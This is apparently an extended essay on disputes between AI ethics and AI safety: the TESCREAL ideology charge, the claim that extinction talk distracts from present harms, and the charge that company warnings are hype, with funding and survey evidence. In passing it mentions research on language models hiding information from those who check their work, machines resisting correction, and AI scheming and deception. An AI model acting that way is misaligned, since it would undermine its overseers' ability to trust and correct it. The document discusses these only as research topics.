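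Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone working on AGI subscribes to these ideologies, but maintain that the ideologies drive the race anyway. This is plausible as a claim about who founded and funded the companies. But those people want to build AGI, and some of those who warn of existential risk want to stop them. Gebru and Torres connect the two groups by calling utopia and apocalypse two sides of the same coin, because prominent people who warn of extinction also say that the potential benefits are worth the risk. That describes some company founders, but not Yudkowsky or an academic who would rather nobody built AGI at all. According to Brennan, Torres too supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

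Gebru and Torres trace the ideology back to Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock. Eugenicists encouraged people they considered fit to have children and tried to prevent others from doing so. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, gave the name "transhumanism" to the hope that humanity could transcend itself. Gebru and Torres describe modern transhumanism as part of a second wave of eugenics, with genetic engineering in place of selective breeding. They connect AGI to this history through Ben Goertzel, a Cosmist who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted to create "transhuman AGI". Gebru said at the event that she had expected an indirect link and was surprised to find a direct one.

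The link to eugenics is well documented for transhumanism but weaker for the movements later in the TESCREAL acronym. Effective altruism began in Oxford with a focus on global poverty, and its main tie to Huxley is that some effective altruists are also transhumanists. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* compares condemning a movement for such ties to calling people eugenicists because a great-great-grandfather was one. Even among transhumanists, "eugenics" covers very different policies. *‘More evolved than you’*, an article about spirituality and psychedelics, observes that since the 1970s transhumanists have mostly proposed voluntary enhancement, free from government interference, although some still argue for state programmes. Torres thinks a voluntary programme would restrict people's freedom in practice, which may be true, but an AI safety researcher need not have a view on it.

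The fear of uncontrollable machines also has origins outside this family of ideologies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, long before the Extropians organised, that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

### Attitudes, accountability and testing

Gebru and Torres call the discriminatory attitudes of early eugenicists "pervasive" in the TESCREAL community. They cite messages from a 1996 Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and point to support for Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ. They also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on an internal metric that subtracted points for an IQ of 100 and added them only for IQs above 120. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023)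 cites the early longtermist Nick Beckstead's argument that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries are more innovative and productive.

Brennan does not answer the evidence about race, but does defend the movements' repugnant thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person for 50 years is better than letting an unimaginably large number of people get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan points out that analytic philosophers routinely discuss such cases and seldom act on them. This is a fair defence of the thought experiments, but it does not address the mailing list or the hiring metric. Brennan's stronger evidence is that large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy support charities for people alive now as well as work on the far future. The quotations show that some influential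 people held ugly views and that others tolerated them. Showing that such views are "pervasive" would require comparing how common they are in these movements and among other computer scientists. Gebru herself said at the event that AI in general has always had eugenicist undertones.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. On this view, a company that says it is protecting humanity's future can release harmful products and still pass for a safety organisation. Gebru and Torres cite Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. They also cite image generators with millions of users that were trained on LAION-5B, a set of five billion images that its publishers took down in December 2023 after child sexual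 abuse material was found in it. As evidence of indifference, they quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who, when asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, replied that after extinction all these other issues "cease to even matter".

All this makes the harm and the indifference clear enough. To show that safety talk helped a company escape responsibility, one would also want evidence that a regulator or court let it off for that reason. The word "safety" can also make it harder for a company to escape responsibility. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find this definition appealing, but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. If people adopted it, a company with a discriminatory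 product could hardly claim to have made the product safe.

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems", a recommendation that has less to do with eugenics than the rest of the paper. One reason is that engineers test a product against its intended job, but a system meant for every task has no specific job, so nobody can design a test of what people should and should not use it for. Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more, and withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got authoritative-sounding nonsense from it. Gebru and Torres also report that a start-up translating Ethiopian languages lost investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although large models do poorly in those languages.

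Brennan's reply does not address this recommendation. AI companies partly answer it in practice by testing general systems for particular dangers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, describe how the companies' safety frameworks set triggers for help with weapons of mass destruction, for cyberattacks and for loss of control. But such tests miss dangers that are not on the list, and Silva and Oduro found that most of the frameworks have no trigger for racial discrimination. Someone who fears losing control of a very general system could still support Gebru and Torres's recommendation, because a translation program has far fewer capabilities for its makers to lose control of.

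### What the origin of a belief can show

Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody thinks a correlation coefficient is wrong for that reason. When people can examine the grounds for a claim directly, it does not matter who first made it. This applies to the argument that a machine will resist correction, because an engineer can look for such behaviour in a trained model without knowing anything about Huxley. The forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' method to the critics, and traces their own talk of end-times belief to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. If a position could be refuted by its origins, this history would count against the critics' position too.

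Concern about extinction doesn't depend on longtermism either. At the event, Torres explained the longtermist reasoning with an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the reachable universe, against 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty. If every possible life counts equally, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10^40 is worth 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today, which would outweigh almost any present need. But Brennan says that longtermist philosophers themselves mostly treat such results as paradoxes to escape from, and that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon. Someone who puts the chance of extinction in the next 30 years at 5% can multiply it by the eight billion people alive now and get 400 million expected deaths, without counting any future people. Brennan says the real disagreement is about whether the 5%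 is anywhere near right.

A claim's origins matter more when people can't check it and have to trust whoever makes it. Nobody can verify that 5% estimate as they would a theorem, so a reader can reasonably ask where the forecaster learned the subject, who pays them, and whether they would lose friends by naming a lower number. Bias from any of these sources would not make the estimate false, but it would be a reason to give it less weight.

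Torres's second worry about trust came from reading about utopian movements that became violent. Torres noticed that many combined a vision of a perfect future with the belief that good ends justify harsh means, and came to fear the same of longtermism. Brennan replies that Torres has found little sign of anyone acting on the extreme conclusions, and that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of their main donors. People in these movements call refusing to follow an argument past a certain point "getting off the crazy train", though they struggle to explain why they stop where they do. Torres's worry is a good reason to watch a powerful person who believes both in a perfect future and in using harsh means to reach it, but it doesn't apply to someone who believes in neither.

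### The culture and money of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues linked to Princeton studied the community directly in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which *First Monday* also published in 2024. They asked how AI safety sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational habits, and examined four: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. To illustrate this, they imagine an undergraduate who wants to understand the ethics of AI. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, picks a career on the advice of the same circle, goes to work on language models at a company, and spends her free time reading safety papers on the forums.

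A community like this can do good research, but agreement within it is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten forecasters who learned the subject from the same book and forum don't hold ten independent opinions. The same is true of any close-knit academic field, including AI ethics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. When someone posted Ahmed and her colleagues' abstract on LessWrong, it drew three comments, including a complaint about the large blocks of text, but none discussed the findings.

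The early funding decisions also depended on a small circle of people. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm in public. Explaining the decision, Holden Karnofsky wrote that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom or the staff of Yudkowsky's institute. Others at the organisation noted that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs. When a funder relies on the judgement of a few people, it is fair to criticise that judgement and their published views on race and intelligence, even if Karnofsky was right about the state of expertise at the time.

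The amount of money involved is another reason to scrutinize the funding. Gebru and Torres report that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and that Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first year or so. Gebru said at the event that ten years earlier she could avoid these people, whom much of the field laughed at. By 2023 they were behind so much of the funding that she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. Researchers who take money from drug or tobacco companies have to accept questions about it, and there is no obvious reason to exempt those who take it from a philanthropist with a theory about the fate of humanity.

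Other critics object to the funders' methods rather than their intellectual ancestry. In a July 2024 debate, the philosopher Alice Crary argued for abandoning effective altruism altogether. Effective altruists say they follow reason and evidence, but Crary (2024) argued in *Open to Debate* that they mean a highly technical programme of controlled trials and welfare economics, far from what most people mean by those words. However, Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) acknowledges that professional philosophers find the movement hard to abandon and often consider the attacks on it "crappy". In a philosophy department, at least, some people would not hold a connection with effective altruism against an applicant.

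### Scholars take up the argument

Scholars have since begun to cite the TESCREAL argument in passing. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists Gebru and Torres among those who dispute the motives and values behind claims about AGI. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres recommends the framework for studying the root causes of the AGI race instead of its effects on society. Torres writes that the movement believes humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while keeping it under its builders' control. This description leaves out everyone who wants to stop developing AGI.

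Silva and Oduro make the most ambitious later use of Gebru and Torres's work. They used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. They also found 254 papers about race, of which only three described the harm in safety terms. Several of the others had found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed people who speak African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. Citing Gebru and Torres, Silva and Oduro conclude that the omission comes from the safety movement's intellectual roots.

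The count is useful, but it does not test that explanation. Silva and Oduro's definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, so part of the gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely more on measures that avoid the problem, such as the words each abstract uses. Also, about a third of the safety papers are on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, and an abstract on that subject rarely needs to mention any community. Counting how often safety papers name other groups would help to distinguish neglect of Black people from neglect of people in general.

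Silva and Oduro also found that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Little of what the field publishes at these conferences reflects apocalyptic beliefs, even if such beliefs inspired its founders.

### How the charge reaches one researcher

Yoshua Bengio had not been involved in any of the seven movements. In May 2023 he wrote a blog post about "rogue AI" that cited Bostrom, and Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. People of Color in Tech reported the tweet in an article about the racist foundations of these ideologies. At the July event Gebru was more sympathetic, saying that she had known Bengio for a long time, that he had not been in the bundle, and that he had talked to Tegmark and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". She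 attributed Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind partly to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

Critics thus treated a phrase, a citation, a conversation and a student as signs of Bengio's and Hinton's ideology. None of these is evidence about their views on eugenics. Anyone who writes on existential risk will probably have to cite Bostrom, if only to disagree, and "rogue AI" plainly describes what worried Bengio. Bengio and Hinton were famous enough to disregard the criticism, but a postdoc who uses the same words has less protection.

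Funding can link researchers to more distant people and organizations. Globaia's guide lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Elon Musk's company. The money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. Anyone who skims the list will think that effective altruists paid Musk, and may also associate him with a graduate student whose stipend comes from the grant.

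Critics can even apply the label to a way of writing. The blog post *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction* describes TESCREAL as the version of reactionary philosophy that leans towards the analytic tradition, the style of argument that many philosophers in English-speaking universities learn as students.

A researcher can't easily answer the charge by disowning the beliefs. Gebru and Torres say that the ideologies drive the race whether or not a given participant holds them, so saying "I'm not a longtermist" doesn't contradict their claim. This is a reasonable account of institutions, since people often serve purposes they don't share, but it becomes a problem when a colleague applies it to someone's character.

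Suppose a computer scientist studies whether language models can hide information from the people who check their work. She thinks AI could kill everyone within her lifetime, which she would consider bad enough even without counting people not yet born. She has published an article against longtermism. Open Philanthropy funds two of her doctoral students, as she discloses in the acknowledgements of her papers. She applies for a post at a university where one member of the hiring committee has read *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

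The committee member sees the funder's name and concludes that the grantee is probably a longtermist. But she has published an article arguing against longtermism, which is far better evidence of her beliefs than the funder's other grants. The guess might be a decent one about a stranger if, say, seven in ten of the funder's AI grantees were longtermists. Inferring from the grant that she believes IQ measures human worth would take several more guesses, each weaker than the last.

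The committee might fairly ask whether the funder of her grant chose her topic, whether it can see or delay her results, and whether she could keep her laboratory going if it withdrew. Without noticing, she might have drifted towards questions the funder likes, and rejecting longtermism would not protect her from that. Other people can repeat her experiments, which can relieve some of the suspicion. They can't test her estimate of the chance of extinction in the same way, so the committee may reasonably give it little weight.

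The committee examines both candidates properly if it puts the same questions to one whose fairness research Google funds. But if it rejects the existential-risk researcher because of the acknowledgement, without asking them, it harms her career over beliefs she does not hold.

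## From 2023 to 2025, the distraction charge is put to the test

A hiring committee could also reject that researcher even if it didn't care what she believes about the far future, because hiring her would leave one less post for someone working on biased software. This is the distraction charge, which Crawford had made in 2016 and other scholars developed further after the extinction statement of May 2023. Unlike the ideology charge, it is partly a claim about where money, jobs and attention go, so people can check it against records, though hardly anyone did at first.

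### The argument in full

In Noema, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar argue that a government can pass only so many laws a year, academics can think about only so many dangers, and money spent on one problem is not available for another. They add that people take cues from one another about what to worry about, so if famous scientists call extinction a global priority, regulators and other researchers will focus on it too. Three of the four writers belong to Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the other is a Google vice president, so a researcher could face the distraction charge from people well outside AI ethics.

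They give examples of what might go wrong. A regulator who fears a rogue AI may restrict the open release of models and training data, which could hamper efforts to make AI systems transparent or prevent monopolies. Researchers who have to fill in a questionnaire about existential risk may spend less time asking whether their results are reproducible or their model amplifies bias.

They also claim that the damage runs only one way, so that work on present harms does not hold back work on extinction. Scarcity alone can't explain this, because an hour a regulator spends on bias is also an hour not spent on extinction. They seem to reason that any path to extinction passes through present problems, such as manipulation and autonomous weapons, so solving those problems would block it. But they grant that some research on existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI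 systems, would probably bring benefits soon. Each kind of work can therefore help the other, and they differ at most in how much.

The fullest academic version of the charge came from bioethics. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) compare the alarm about AI to a Buddhist tale in which a falling fruit hits a hare, the hare decides that the earth is ending, and the other animals join it in a stampede. They argue that existential risk makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight and neglect other things, including present harms. In one preliminary study, for example, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They say AI's benefits are neglected too, such as two new antibiotics that researchers found with its help. Like Lazar and his co-authors, they ask why AI should come ahead of nuclear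 weapons and climate change, which they assume are at least as likely to threaten humanity's existence. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker adds that most people in the technology industry needn't worry about a biased algorithm refusing them a loan or parole, which is close to Crawford's point about affluent white men.

Jecker and colleagues don't measure any diversion of attention. They do cite a 2023 poll in which *Nature* asked 1,600 scientists about AI tools in research, and in which most respondents worried about immediate problems. For example, 58% said that results could entrench bias in the data. If anything this counts against the charge, since it suggests that a year of headlines about extinction had not distracted these scientists very much. (The poll was about AI in science, though, where few people would think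 of extinction first.)

Neither group wants the research to stop. Richards and his co-authors write that some research on low-probability extinction events is worthwhile, and object only to ranking extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Jecker and colleagues want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns. A referee who rejects a sound paper because they consider its subject a distraction therefore goes further than the most careful people who make the charge.

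### What has to be true

The distraction charge holds only if existential risk draws a limited resource away from work on present harms, and that resource does less good in its new use.

Suppose a foundation spends a total of T, of which X goes to existential risk from AI, P to AI's present harms and O to everything else. Then T = X + P + O, and from one year to the next

ΔP = ΔT − ΔX − ΔO.

If the foundation starts a $1 million programme on existential risk, work on present harms loses $1 million only if total spending stays the same and nothing else is cut. If the donor adds $1 million, or takes it from its opera funding, funding for present harms doesn't change. But a budget for AI ethics that rises from $2 million to $2.5 million has still lost $500,000 if it would otherwise have reached $3 million. Nobody can observe the budget the foundation would otherwise have set, so rising budgets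 alone can't refute the distraction charge.

Whether the money does less good in its new use depends on how large the risk is and whether anyone can reduce it. Richards and his co-authors compare the risk to that of a meteor strike, on which society spends little because one is so unlikely. But people can estimate the odds of a meteor strike from past ones, and Jecker and colleagues themselves quote Yudkowsky's observation that AI offers no such statistics. Richards and his co-authors are therefore assuming the low probability that the other side disputes. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects instead that policymakers can't design controls for a superhuman system that does not exist yet, so money and attention spent on trying are wasted. That would be a good reason to focus on present harms even if the risk were large. A safety researcher would answer that people can learn something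 about future models from experiments on current ones.

### Grunewald looks for the losses

In late 2023 Grunewald, who works on AI governance and leans towards the safety side, noticed that people kept asserting or denying the distraction charge without looking at any data. Grunewald reviewed five kinds of evidence and found no clear sign of distraction, but called each kind weak on its own. Swoboda and colleagues later relied on this review.

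Policy was one test of the charge. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislators' attention from existing ones, yet she called the order quite comprehensive. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November supports the charge more, because three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers replied that national governments and existing international processes were better suited to address present harms. That division of labour is sensible if those governments and processes do address them, but the summit had a limited number of sessions, and existential risk took most of them.

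Grunewald also analysed Google searches since January 2022. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 and for Emily Bender by 0.4, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald singles out copyright as the possible exception among present harms, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at −0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to −0.02. Even so, searches for AI ethics were one standard deviation higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before. The estimates depend on the assumption that, once general interest in AI is taken into account, no hidden factor, such as a television interview about both subjects, drives interest in both. Grunewald admits that this assumption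 is false.

Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker all had sudden jumps in Twitter followers around the time existential risk became big news, or soon after. A public quarrel brings followers to both sides, so these jumps could easily have happened without anyone becoming more concerned about present harms.

Grant figures are more useful evidence. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Ford's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to efforts on AI's present harms, but they didn't say by when. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so those made in August 2023 may reflect what they thought before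 the extinction statement. The recipients are also some of the best-known organisations in the field, and the figures leave out researchers whose applications failed.

Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that climate change distracts from habitat loss or bird deaths. Grunewald was not fully reassured, because air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths and perhaps more people should complain that climate change gets the attention. Grunewald thought the argument about distraction was itself something of a distraction, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. That is probably right about AI policy, but whether colleagues believe the charge still matters to a researcher waiting on a job application.

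### Attention and worry

The pandemic was a better test of what psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", the idea that worrying about one threat makes people worry less about others. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, followed surveys, news and Twitter in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but didn't worry about it any less. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and also found little decline in concern. However, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that tweets about the climate expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged. That effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over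 the next two years.

The Twitter result may partly reflect attention, since people tweet about what is in front of them, but it also suggests that worry may be limited too. Attention looks more like a fixed quantity than worry does. The distinction matters for AI because the most careful experiments on the distraction charge measured something closer to worry.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite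 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction charge can be tested by comparing these readers' ratings of immediate risks with the control group's. The adjusted P value in the table accounts for the number of tests, and a small one means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

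| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
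| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction made people care less about immediate harms, these changes should be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The exception concerns how much immediate harms matter, which is close to what critics have in mind, and its P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. The P value there implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the earlier one. A simple average of the two estimates gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real.

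Participants also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw. This is good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Ratings also don't force a choice between risks, so a participant who gives extinction an eight can still give discrimination a nine. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings, which force some choice, in the first two experiments, but their published test of the distraction charge uses the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes words the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

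### The philosophers' reconstruction

In a November 2025 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Swoboda and colleagues set out the charge as a formal argument and examined whether its premises were true. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The argument is valid, so anyone who denies that such talk distracts from present harms has to reject a premise.

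For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long dominated policy in other industries too, and tobacco and oil executives usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported" but allow that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data first, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

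The examples are persuasive about politicians, since a legislature distracted from deepfakes would not pass laws on them. But the reconstruction makes the charge depend on hype and corporate influence, while Richards and his co-authors had a simpler argument for the same conclusion, based on limited money and time. The conclusion could therefore be true even if the premises about hype and corporate influence are false. If no executive had ever mentioned extinction, and a university had quietly turned its only lectureship in technology ethics into one in AI safety, none of the four effects would have occurred, but ethics research would still have lost a job. Swoboda and colleagues do reply that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain without the other losing. They rely on Grunewald for evidence, so the two reviews are not independent.

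### Where one award excludes another

Public concern about two problems can grow at once, but faculty posts, grant money and conference slots are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise, regulators' attention and the setting of institutional agendas. These are also the areas where a researcher on existential risk would suffer professionally, and where an ethics scholar has the most reason to see that researcher as a rival.

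In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". They cite OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman AI, the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety, and the Alignment Project, which the British government launched in July 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropists.

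The $336 million is a total since 2017, taken from an online tally of Open Philanthropy's grants database that Müller and Spielkamp cite in a footnote. A reader could easily take it for two years' spending, because they mention it in the same sentence as grants that OpenAI has made "since 2023". It made up about 12% of the $2.8 billion Open Philanthropy had given to all causes. In 2023 the foundation spent about $46 million on AI safety, and OpenAI's grant programme, announced that December, was worth $10 million.

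For comparison, the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists €1.8 million for 38 civil society organisations, most of which work on problems such as surveillance and workers' rights. The fund is only one of several on that side, so the two figures don't measure the whole of either field, but they do make the complaint about outsized resources understandable.

A large difference in funding does not show that AI safety took money from AI ethics. The other 88% of Open Philanthropy's money went to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. If it had never funded AI safety, the money would more likely have gone to those causes than to audits of hiring software. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan asking why anyone would pay for malaria nets when there is a robot apocalypse to stop, and malaria nets are probably a better example than AI ethics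 of what lost funding from this donor. AI ethics is more likely to have lost public money. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. The other $15 million might otherwise have paid for research on fairness, or for something unrelated to AI.

Müller and Spielkamp also cite the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) as evidence that effective altruist ideas, staff and money are spreading through politics and philanthropy. The fund complains of a "flood" of Silicon Valley money into effective altruism, but it attributes its own grantees' shortage of money to the war in Ukraine, the climate emergency, inflation and an unstable economy. An interviewee at the MacArthur Foundation told the fund that American support for work against algorithmic bias,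 which had surged with the racial justice movement of 2020, was already declining. The fund published this in June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, so the statement can hardly have caused the decline. Foundations also said the excitement over ChatGPT was making it easier to win support for work on AI and society.

The same interviews show that some foundations do treat funding as zero-sum. Their leaders hesitate to fund work on AI because it would take money from causes they already support, such as democracy or young migrants. Money is limited in these cases, but existential risk is not what competes for it.

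Political access may be a stronger example for the critics. The European AI & Society Fund worries that policymakers treat the Future of Life Institute as the voice of civil society, and so wrongly think they have heard from groups that represent affected communities. Müller and Spielkamp add that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Seats at a hearing and jobs in a senator's office are limited, but showing that someone lost out would still require finding out who else would have had them.

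### Records that could settle it

The European AI & Society Fund could support only one in 20 of the proposals it received for its small project grants in 2023. The applicants were civil society groups concerned with AI's effects on society, so they were mostly competing with one another. The fund has also grown since the distraction charge became prominent, from 14 foundations supporting 30 organisations in June 2023 to 17 funding partners supporting 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 2025.

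The most useful grant records would come from calls open to both fields, such as a government programme on "trustworthy AI", and would include the applications, the referees' scores and the funding cutoff. Suppose a programme funded ten projects, three of them on existential risk, and ethics proposals ranked eleventh and twelfth. Without those three, both ethics proposals would have been funded. If the next proposals on the list were instead about faster chips, ethics research lost no funding in that round. Where the fields have separate calls, one would compare how a funder's spending on present harms changed after it began to fund existential risk with how such spending changed over the same years at similar funders that never did.

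Müller and Spielkamp come closest to counting jobs. They looked through vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 and thought there were fewer research openings on AI's effects on society than on speculative dangers. They give no totals, and a company's vacancies on one day are weak evidence of how universities hire.

To test the charge at universities, a researcher would collect job advertisements in computer science, philosophy, law and related subjects from about 2015, and record who paid for each post and the field of the person appointed. A post that a donor endows specifically for AI safety takes nothing from ethics unless the university adds its own money or drops another search to make room. But candidates from both fields might apply for an open post in "AI and society", and the shortlists would show whether they did. If ethics appointments fell at universities that took money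 for existential risk, and held steady at similar universities that didn't, the critics would have a strong case.

The same records would show whether existential-risk candidates lose open competitions to equally strong candidates from other fields, which is the opposite complaint. They could also help show whether AI safety draws talent away from AI ethics. A doctoral student who chooses safety is lost to ethics only if they would likely have chosen ethics otherwise, and many computer scientists would probably have chosen something like computer vision. Application forms that list a second choice of supervisor would give some idea of what students would otherwise have studied.

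Universities and funders keep most of this information private, and asking the people who lost out won't easily replace it. When the European AI & Society Fund surveyed its grantees in confidence, it found they feared that discussing their fundraising openly would hurt their chances of getting grants.

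## From 2023 to 2026, the hype charge grows as companies issue warnings themselves

The charge that AI companies' warnings are hype depends a good deal on why an executive would say the company's own product might kill everyone. No records show that reason, whereas grant records could at least show whether AI safety took money from AI ethics. In May 2023, after the heads of three AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, critics wondered whether it was just more hype, as in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. By the autumn of 2026, company staff were publicly giving odds of human extinction, which gave both sides much more to argue about.

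People who make the charge often combine three claims: that AI companies invented the fear of extinction, that the companies benefit from it, and that academics who repeat it help the companies. Old books and letters can show who voiced the fear first. Whether companies benefit depends on how the fear affects investment, sales and law. Academics could help a company without meaning to, so their sincerity wouldn't disprove the third claim.

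### Whether the companies invented the fear

In October 2026 the British magazine *Prospect* introduced an essay by the science writer Philip Ball by calling extinction by AI a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Yet the essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, neither of which came from an AI company. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) describes much earlier examples. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and Alan Turing warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control.

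Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been writing about existential risk from AI for more than a decade when OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015. Anthropic followed in 2021. When Crawford complained in June 2016 that superintelligence was attracting millions of dollars, OpenAI was a six-month-old nonprofit with no product to sell.

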